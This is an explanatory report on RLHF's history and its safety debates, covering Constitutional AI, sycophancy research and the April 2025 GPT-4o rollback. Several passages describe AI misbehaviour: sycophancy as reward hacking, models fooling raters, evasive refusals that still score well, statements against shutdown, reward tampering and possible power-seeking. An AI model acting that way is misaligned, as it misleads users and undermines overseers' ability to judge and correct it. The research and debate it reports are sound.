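The safety researcher who tentatively suggested leaving RLHF to companies wanted colleagues to work on failures RLHF wouldn't fix, such as a model that learns to earn good ratings instead of doing what people want. Someone replied that safety researchers might try versions of RLHF that companies wouldn't bother with. For example, Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had tried to make its reward model's error rate extremely low.

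Later research partly supports Christiano. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better practice could fix, such as careless raters, from those that no form of RLHF can fully solve, such as people's inability to judge difficult work and a model's ability to mislead them. Many of the examples come from experiments with trained models, which nobody could have run if RLHF had existed only in blog posts. But the survey appeared after ChatGPT, when researchers could already study plenty of failures in commercial products, so it doesn't show that they needed to start in 2017.

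### Parts for later safety methods

Debate and recursive reward modelling, like RLHF, need a model that can learn from a slow and expensive judge. OpenAI's book-summarizing project was an early attempt to train a model on a task that people can't easily judge directly. Few raters have time to read a whole book, so the model summarized short passages and then summarized those summaries. People judged one step at a time, and OpenAI used RLHF to train the model at each step.

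Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, is a clearer case of building on RLHF. Anthropic started with a model it had already trained to be helpful using human feedback. The model answered harmful requests, then criticized and rewrote its answers according to a written list of principles. Anthropic used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. Next, an AI model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, replacing human judgements of harmlessness. Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

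Constitutional AI also responded to a flaw that earlier RLHF had exposed. Casper and colleagues note that raters may prefer evasive answers when they have to check them against several requirements. A model can then score well on harmlessness by refusing to say anything useful. The project aimed instead for a model that would explain its objections.

This is good evidence that safety researchers reused RLHF, but the new method was also commercially attractive because AI judgements cost much less than human ones. It doesn't fully solve the problem of supervising systems more capable than people, because the AI judge can make mistakes.

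Jan Leike, who was running OpenAI's alignment work, described a further step in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If an AI system wrote a large program that no person could check, a second system could point out possible bugs, and a person could check each one much more easily than search the whole program. Developers could train the second system with RLHF and use it to help people judge the first. Leike did not expect RLHF alone to remain adequate. It depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better, and he thought they would no longer be able to do so as AI systems took on harder tasks.

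### Engineering skill and access to real products

Christiano thinks that putting an idea into practice teaches researchers things they can't learn from theory. He cites his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often dismisses safety plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replies that some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF in which AI assistants help the raters, and that engineers can build complex things in small steps. He fears that if the safety community avoided every problem whose solution would be useful, it would have no engineering experience when it needed it.

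Ouyang and colleagues similarly argued that InstructGPT let them test alignment methods on customers' requests, whereas most earlier alignment research had used theory, small artificial problems or public datasets. They acknowledged that improving existing models does not address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems.

The work may also have given safety researchers more influence inside companies. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a project on aligning superhuman AI, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike told 80,000 Hours that nobody had forced OpenAI to make this commitment. His team's success with products probably helped its standing, though there is no direct evidence that it won him the computing power. OpenAI disbanded the project's team less than a year later.

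### Truthfulness, toxicity and control

Ouyang and colleagues measured several safety-related changes between GPT-3 and InstructGPT:

| What they measured | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Making things up when the answer should come only from the text provided | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | About twice as many |
| Toxic answers when told to be respectful | About 25% fewer |
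| Toxic answers with no such instruction | About the same |
| Toxic answers when told to be toxic | Many more |
| Bias on two standard tests | No significant improvement |

The first result is the most impressive, but RLHF doesn't fully explain it, because the SFT version of the model made up facts even less often. On TruthfulQA, the paper's summary reports a doubling, but its detailed results describe the gains as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on that benchmark than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

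Greater obedience better explains the toxicity results. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at being either polite or offensive on request. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm. On the bias tests, telling the model to be respectful increased its measured bias because it became more certain of its answers, whether or not they were stereotypes.

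Later assistants learned to refuse many harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues report that RLHF had not made models robust to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around their restrictions. They also report that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. The cause is unclear, but OpenAI had chosen its raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. Even these raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so what counted as "what people want" depended partly on whom OpenAI hired and what it told them.

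### Answers that only look good

Critics say RLHF hides problems because it trains a model to produce answers that look good to a rater. Leike accepted much of this in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He said RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes people would find. Developers hope the system learns to make no mistakes at all, but it could learn to make only the ones people miss, and raters would score it the same either way.

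Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only a flat image. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, so that it only seemed to be reaching the object. Text can mislead people too. In another experiment, people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, despite having unlimited time.

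Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF and compare them with RLHF-trained ones. They can also give a model a weak rater, then have a stronger one check what the weak one missed. In his view, this makes it easier to create realistic examples of AI systems misleading people, which researchers need in order to test solutions.

This is a good answer where researchers are concerned, but a weaker one for the public and for companies deciding whether to release a product, because they usually see only the finished model. Critics worry that the model's good behaviour gives people a false sense of security and stops them looking for deeper solutions. Christiano doubts that leaving the visible problems unsolved would have pushed anyone towards deeper solutions. He expects companies would have used RLHF later or hidden the same problems with cruder methods.

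### How a small preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the best-documented harm. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In 2023, Casper and colleagues could say only that models were sycophantic even before RLHF training, that RLHF sometimes made them more so, and that nobody knew how much of the sycophancy RLHF caused.

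Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, have since worked out when RLHF makes it worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. If RLHF reaches its ideal trade-off between reward and drift, the new share is

p_new = p + p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the answers that agree with the user, and m_correct is the same average over those that don't. As before, r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Z is p · m_agree + (1 − p) · m_correct, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Sycophancy rises whenever m_agree is larger than m_correct.

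Suppose a user has the wrong deadline for a tax return. The starting model agrees with the mistake 30% of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement to correction and choose it 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. With β at 0.5, RLHF raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 39%. With β at 0.1, which lets the model drift further from the starting model, the rate rises to 76%, so the raters' mild bias makes agreement the model's usual behaviour.

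Corrections can become less common even when they score higher on average than agreeing answers. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.5 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 2. The agreeing answers average 0.65. But the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that agreement becomes slightly more common when β is 0.5, though it becomes less common when β is 1.

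Because of the factor p(1 − p), the change is small when the starting model almost always or almost never agrees. A model that is confident of the facts is therefore harder to make sycophantic. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on a substantial share of prompts.

They also show that generating several answers and sending the one with the highest score can increase sycophancy in the same way. Google used a similar method for LaMDA, although it ranked replies by different qualities. So a company that had never used reinforcement learning could still have had this problem if it selected answers by what people liked.

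One proposed solution to sycophancy is to subtract a penalty for agreeing with the user from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. This changes ordinary RLHF as little as possible. But developers would presumably need to recognize when a user's belief is false, which is hardest on disputed questions.

Newer training methods that use automatic checks don't remove reward hacking either. If a model passes a software test without solving the problem, the designers wrote a poor test. Shapira and colleagues point out that with human feedback, the reward model can reflect its raters' preferences accurately and still favour agreement, because the raters preferred it.

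### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the company had made several changes, including adding a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

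Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it scored well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Two years earlier, Leike had told 80,000 Hours that developers should never check a model with the same signal they used to train it. OpenAI came close to doing that when it trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also used such ratings as one of the measures in its trial with users. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. This is the strongest evidence for the charge of false security, though the failure was partly due to how OpenAI tested the model.

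Better raters might not be enough, because many users like being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people read or had conversations about personal conflicts. Those who received sycophantic answers were 28% less willing to repair the relationship when the chat was imagined and 10% less willing when it was live. Yet they rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

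People also prefer sycophantic AI when they use it for longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed their personal dilemmas with an AI system over several weeks. The sycophantic version made them feel good at the time but did not increase their humility or their connection to other people. Given a choice, most picked it over more balanced versions because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

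Companies have a commercial reason to build flattering assistants, whether or not they use RLHF. The safety researchers developed an efficient way to act on that incentive, though they did not create the incentive itself.

### Whether imitation would have been safer

Some critics would rather have assistants that only imitate text, because a model that predicts what people write should behave in roughly familiar ways. They fear that RLHF changes a model in ways that are hard to predict and makes it act more like an agent with its own goals. Anthropic researchers found that some RLHF-trained models wrote that they did not want to be shut down.

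However, the same study found that large models made similar statements before RLHF. Christiano also notes that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the changes these critics describe. Capable people pursue goals, so an assistant trained to imitate them will act as an agent even without reinforcement learning.

He does accept that a model trained with RLHF is likely to look for whatever earns high ratings, which in an extreme case could include manipulating the raters, whereas a model that imitates good examples isn't pushed to do this. Even so, he thinks RLHF is probably no more dangerous than imitation if the two models are equally useful, though he calls the question complicated. Nobody has published a thorough comparison of equally useful models trained each way. InstructGPT's SFT version was less toxic than its RLHF version, but its answers were also less useful, so that comparison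 doesn't settle the question.

### Should safety researchers do commercially useful work?

Christiano thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by refusing to make it better at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. The tactic might suit someone whose only goal is lower taxes, but it is a poor way to reduce the harm taxes do.

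The comparison is less persuasive to someone who thinks delay is the most valuable thing safety researchers can achieve, since that person resembles the opponent of taxes. Christiano's case therefore depends on how much the work improves safety for each week of acceleration.

One critic argued that safety researchers should choose projects that measurements show don't improve general capabilities, such as detecting hidden backdoors or unusual inputs. Competition and wishful thinking, the critic said, make it too easy for researchers to convince themselves that a useful product is also a safety advance. The critic's list of general capabilities included helpfulness and following clear instructions, both of which RLHF improved.

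Christiano replied that unreliability and false statements are major obstacles to selling AI products, so almost any practical safety improvement has commercial value. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress than one unit of safety progress alone. If each unit of capability progress does as much harm as X units of safety progress do good, his choice is better when

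10 − X > 1

so it is better as long as X is less than 9. He guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored such side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. But RLHF could be an exception to an average like this, and the critic thought it was, because InstructGPT had helped ChatGPT arrive much earlier.

Christiano objected more to the way companies attract attention with their products. He praised Anthropic for training an assistant much like ChatGPT and using it for research without publicity. Safety researchers could in principle have had the benefits of RLHF without the boom, but OpenAI's researchers published their method and worked for a company with customers, so the decision to release a product wasn't theirs alone.

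By the time ChatGPT came out, the two sides were closer on what to do next. One safety researcher who defended the early work thought safety researchers should no longer spend much time refining plain RLHF, and said most practitioners agreed. Christiano also says not every improvement to RLHF is alignment work. He favours research on failures too rare or too dangerous to train on directly, on questions whose answers people can't judge, and on models that have information they don't report.

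Even research on how AI systems fail can help make them more capable. One participant in the discussion imagined two researchers studying an AI agent that learns to tamper with its own reward. They stop it by punishing behaviour that comes close to tampering. When they also reward it for exploring, it behaves well for a long time and then tampers anyway. The researchers have learned how such a safeguard can fail, but they may also have shown that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable.

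### Which benefits depended on starting early

OpenAI's customers were already asking for models that followed instructions and made fewer things up, so those improvements would probably have arrived within months of when they did, even without the safety research. People would also have developed the engineering knowledge, but they might have been less interested in safety. Leike, Irving and Anthropic's founders could lead later projects partly because they had already learned RLHF. Constitutional AI probably depended on that experience, although someone would eventually have tried AI feedback because human raters are expensive.

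According to the safety researcher who defended the original work, one early gain was that it helped move AI companies away from automatic rewards and towards human judgement. Companies have since partly reversed that shift by returning to automatic rewards for training models in mathematics and programming.

The safety benefit that depended most on timing was the chance to find RLHF's failures before millions of people used it. Safety researchers found some of them. Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2019 that their model was exploiting hurried raters, and Stiennon and colleagues measured the effects of too much optimization in 2020. The warning that trained models might pander to their raters dates to 2021, according to Casper and colleagues, and Perez and colleagues documented this sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI could have used those years to prepare, but in April 2025 its release checks still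 included no test for sycophancy.

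## Did the researchers foresee the commercial effect, and what do they say of it now?

The researchers who developed RLHF expected it to make language models more useful to customers, but they left no clear prediction of anything like the chatbot boom. Paul Christiano still defends the work, although he guesses that the publicity around ChatGPT did more harm than good. Most of his former colleagues have said little in public about whether RLHF sped up AI.

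### What people said before ChatGPT

The researchers were open about the method's usefulness. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their work mattered for capabilities as well as safety, and the InstructGPT paper presented alignment as a cheaper way to please customers than training larger models. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note that a researcher outside OpenAI wrote soon after the paper appeared, predicts that it will be "a big deal". Its author thought even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested, because InstructGPT had matched a model about 100 times its size. The note also proposes separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the preference data, which is close to what Christiano and Oliver Habryka were arguing about a year later.

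People disagreed more about whether this usefulness would bring in much money. In early 2023, Habryka said he had spent two years telling people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered it, this was the main disagreement, and most people who thought the research was good for the world didn't believe it would have that effect. He counted Christiano among the doubters but said he might be misremembering the details. He said some of the arguments had taken place online but didn't point to any.

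Christiano replied that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. That doesn't settle what he had said at the time, or whether he had underestimated how much the work would be worth to a company.

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI and had co-written the InstructGPT paper, published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He estimated that the company had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. In the comments, Habryka guessed that only the equivalent of about ten people were doing safety work full time. Alignment made up about 21% of OpenAI's research staff by Hilton's count and about 7% by Habryka's. Much of the gap came from InstructGPT and WebGPT, which Hilton listed as alignment research and Habryka considered almost entirely capabilities research.

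Habryka thought WebGPT, the web-searching system, was one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had worked on. He expected this kind of research to "very drastically increase economical returns from AI" and to encourage other developers to copy it. This nearly forecast what happened, since John Schulman's group went on from WebGPT to build ChatGPT. But Habryka was worried about AI systems that act on the internet, and ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it came out. His main complaint about RLHF in the same discussion was that it led towards systems that are harder to align, and he thought the case for RLHF was more reasonable than the case for WebGPT. Another reader pointed out that researchers at Facebook had published a language model with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT, so OpenAI was not leading the field in this area.

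Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, replied that almost all of the acceleration came from scaling up models or from products that "generate $ and hype and further investment". That describes well what ChatGPT did three months later. He knew that a popular product could speed up AI, but he didn't expect RLHF research to produce one.

He also criticized OpenAI, his former employer, writing that it had meaningfully sped up AI without adequately considering the downsides, although many of its safety-minded staff had objected to particular decisions. But he thought a world with powerful but unused models wouldn't last long and wasn't especially desirable. This is an early version of the overhang argument he later used to defend RLHF, so he can't have invented it to excuse ChatGPT.

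OpenAI also had some warning. According to Hilton, the release of GPT-3 and its developer API had drawn much more attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit". He didn't think OpenAI had predicted this, though he thought doing so would have been "challenging, but not impossible". At least one InstructGPT author therefore knew, before ChatGPT, that an OpenAI release could set off more competition than the company expected.

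Jan Leike had considered a related danger in March 2022, when he proposed building AI systems to help with alignment research. He acknowledged that a very similar system might speed up AI in general more than it sped up alignment. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes his answer that machine learning research will probably become automated anyway, depending mostly on how capable the models are. The critic who quoted him found this answer confusing. Leike was writing about automated research, not RLHF, but he made the same kind of argument as Christiano, who defended his RLHF work by saying that RLHF would have happened sooner or later.

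### Eleven days after the release

On 11 December 2022, Christiano had a long written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour began by saying he feared that AI developers were in a "race to the bottom", but the published transcript does not mention ChatGPT.

Christiano was fairly optimistic about how companies would behave. He expected them to put 5% to 50% of their investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano thought concern about the risks would delay AI by three to six months if they looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical bad scenario. He said developers weren't slowing down yet because they believed existing systems posed an extremely small risk, a belief he shared.

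He brought up RLHF mainly to explain its limits. If human raters train a model not to seize power, he said, it may behave well in every test that people can judge and fail only once it is more capable than they are. He also agreed that RLHF would do little about Alfour's main worry, that an aligned model could become part of a larger system that nobody had aligned.

The transcript is weak evidence of what Christiano and Alfour thought of ChatGPT, because they had chosen their topics in advance and ChatGPT was less than two weeks old. But it already had more than a million users. If either man had thought it was about to start a race between Google and Microsoft, a conversation about racing would have been a natural place to say so.

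### Christiano's defence of the work

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, when Microsoft was investing billions in OpenAI and Google was hurrying to respond. He wrote that he still stood behind his reasons for working on the method between 2017 and 2020, and that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Habryka replied that he was very confused to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success, and the two went on to argue at length about investment and training methods.

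Much later, Christiano added a footnote because readers had understood the post in very different ways. He named Habryka and the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen among those he was answering. He accepted that it would be wrong to dismiss the acceleration as "not that important", even if his work had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. But he still thought that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week had not done major harm and might even have been good, because so few people were doing anything to reduce the risks of AI in 2018.

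On this argument, research can make dangerous AI arrive a week sooner without reducing the time people have to prepare. Suppose dangerous systems would arrive ten years after the public starts paying attention to AI. If both happen a week earlier, people still have ten years to prepare, and the week they lose comes from the quiet period before. The argument fails if the research also shortens those ten years, which it could do by attracting more investment or improving training methods.

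Christiano has been most willing to admit mistakes about how soon the research would pay off. He had expected debate and RLHF for language to work much sooner than they did, and both errors made starting early look more valuable than it was. They are a reason to be cautious about his estimates of the benefits, but little reason to doubt his estimates of the harm.

In October 2023, Christiano discussed the subject at length with Patel, who advertised the interview by asking whether Christiano regretted inventing RLHF. Christiano didn't say he regretted it. Patel suggested that ChatGPT must have brought billions of dollars into AI, and asked why the work had been worth it.

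Christiano said that slower AI development would be good on balance. He thought less press around ChatGPT would probably have been good too, but much less so, because the world had begun preparing for AI much faster after the release. He was glad that governments were discussing policy then rather than a year later. He thought that if a later model had caused the stir instead, there would have been less time between the public noticing AI and the arrival of AI that could kill everyone.

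He was more positive about alignment research as a whole. He thought it could significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year, though he didn't say how much it would reduce the risk.

Patel found the reasoning circular, since slowing AI down is meant to leave more time for alignment research, but alignment research speeds AI up. Christiano answered that alignment research could do more harm than good only if people were also using the time for something else, such as writing laws or preparing for authoritarian governments to misuse AI. He believed people were doing such things, so he accepted that the research has a real downside.

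Christiano also accepted that making AI do what its users want contributes to almost every other danger from AI. A dictator now needs many people to cooperate, and obedient AI systems could replace them. Unreliable AI gives society some protection against this, but Christiano considered it one of the least efficient kinds of protection. He would rather limit computing power or model capabilities first. Someone who fears dictators more than an AI takeover could accept his reasoning and still conclude that the research did more harm than good.

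Christiano told Patel that slowing AI by a year in 2023 would gain only four to six months, because later progress would make up the rest. But he said those months had become more valuable as more people prepared. His defence of research done between 2017 and 2020 therefore doesn't necessarily cover similar research done after ChatGPT.

### What the others have said

Jan Leike has spoken more about RLHF's technical limits than about its effect on the pace of AI. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, but he did not say that his own work on InstructGPT had contributed to the problem.

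Dario Amodei comes closest to addressing RLHF's commercial effect through the explanation his company, Anthropic, gave for holding back Claude in 2022. Anthropic said it did so partly because showing off a very capable system could speed up AI. If this is accurate, several of the people who had developed RLHF foresaw, months before ChatGPT, that releasing a chatbot could have this effect. But Anthropic published its explanation only after ChatGPT's release had made the risk obvious.

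In his interviews about the launch, John Schulman treats ChatGPT's popularity as a pleasant surprise and doesn't discuss whether it made AI more dangerous by speeding up its development.

Geoffrey Irving, Shane Legg and Ryan Lowe do not appear to have said publicly whether they think RLHF sped up AI. Lowe and Leike gave Hilton feedback on a draft of his 2022 post, but Hilton wrote that the views in it were his own, so it is not evidence of theirs.

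In March 2026, Jacob Hilton added a note to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* saying that many of its claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer held many of the opinions in it. He also warned that the company and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". In 2022 he had called OpenAI a great place to work on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He didn't list the opinions he had given up or mention RLHF, so the note shows a loss of trust in the company more than a change of mind about the research.

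### How well insiders and critics can judge

One reader answered Hilton's original post with a parody whose narrator, encouraged by a friend at the tobacco company Philip Morris International, clears up misconceptions about the company. The parody works because people close to a company can get every fact right and still have reasons to present them kindly. Hilton had disclosed that he worked for OpenAI and that Sam Altman and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft. Christiano no longer worked there when he defended RLHF, but he was well known partly for developing it.

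Christiano's inside knowledge is most useful on technical questions, such as how well a model trained only by imitation would have performed, and much less useful for judging the boom. OpenAI's employees knew the product better than anyone, and its popularity still surprised them. They had not learned from training language models how the public, investors or Google's executives would react.

He has also said several things that don't help his case. He criticized OpenAI for speeding up AI before ChatGPT made that a common complaint, he guessed that ChatGPT's publicity was harmful overall, and he volunteered what he considered the best argument that his work had achieved little. This makes it less likely that he is simply defending himself, but people who try to be fair can still judge their own work too kindly.

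The critics also have something at stake. Habryka had warned about RLHF's commercial value for two years, more persistently than anyone else, and the more ChatGPT's success depended on RLHF, the more it vindicated him. His mistaken claim that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT favoured his side of the argument. But he was also willing to revise his views, and after reading the UBS estimate of 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half because he had not expected "something this radical".

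Another critic, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, wrote in 2022 that OpenAI's RLHF team had probably seen a chance to do prestigious, well-paid work and invented a safety justification afterwards. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that they had asked whether a project would make human extinction less likely, and would have dropped it if the answer had been no.

Christiano's account of WebGPT met both conditions. He had talked with its researchers early on, when they were wondering whether the project posed significant risks, and had told them he thought it did not. He believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if anyone had made a convincing case that it was harmful. Wentworth withdrew the accusation and apologized, but he still thought RLHF made alignment harder. The evidence that persuaded him was one participant's word about one project. It supports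 the view that the researchers were sincere, but they could still have misjudged the risks, and they had relied partly on Christiano's judgement.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, criticized Wentworth in the same discussion for trusting his intuitions too much. In 2026, Ngo made his own case against alignment researchers. It carries some extra weight because he knew the people involved and had once defended their approach, but it is more about scaling than RLHF.
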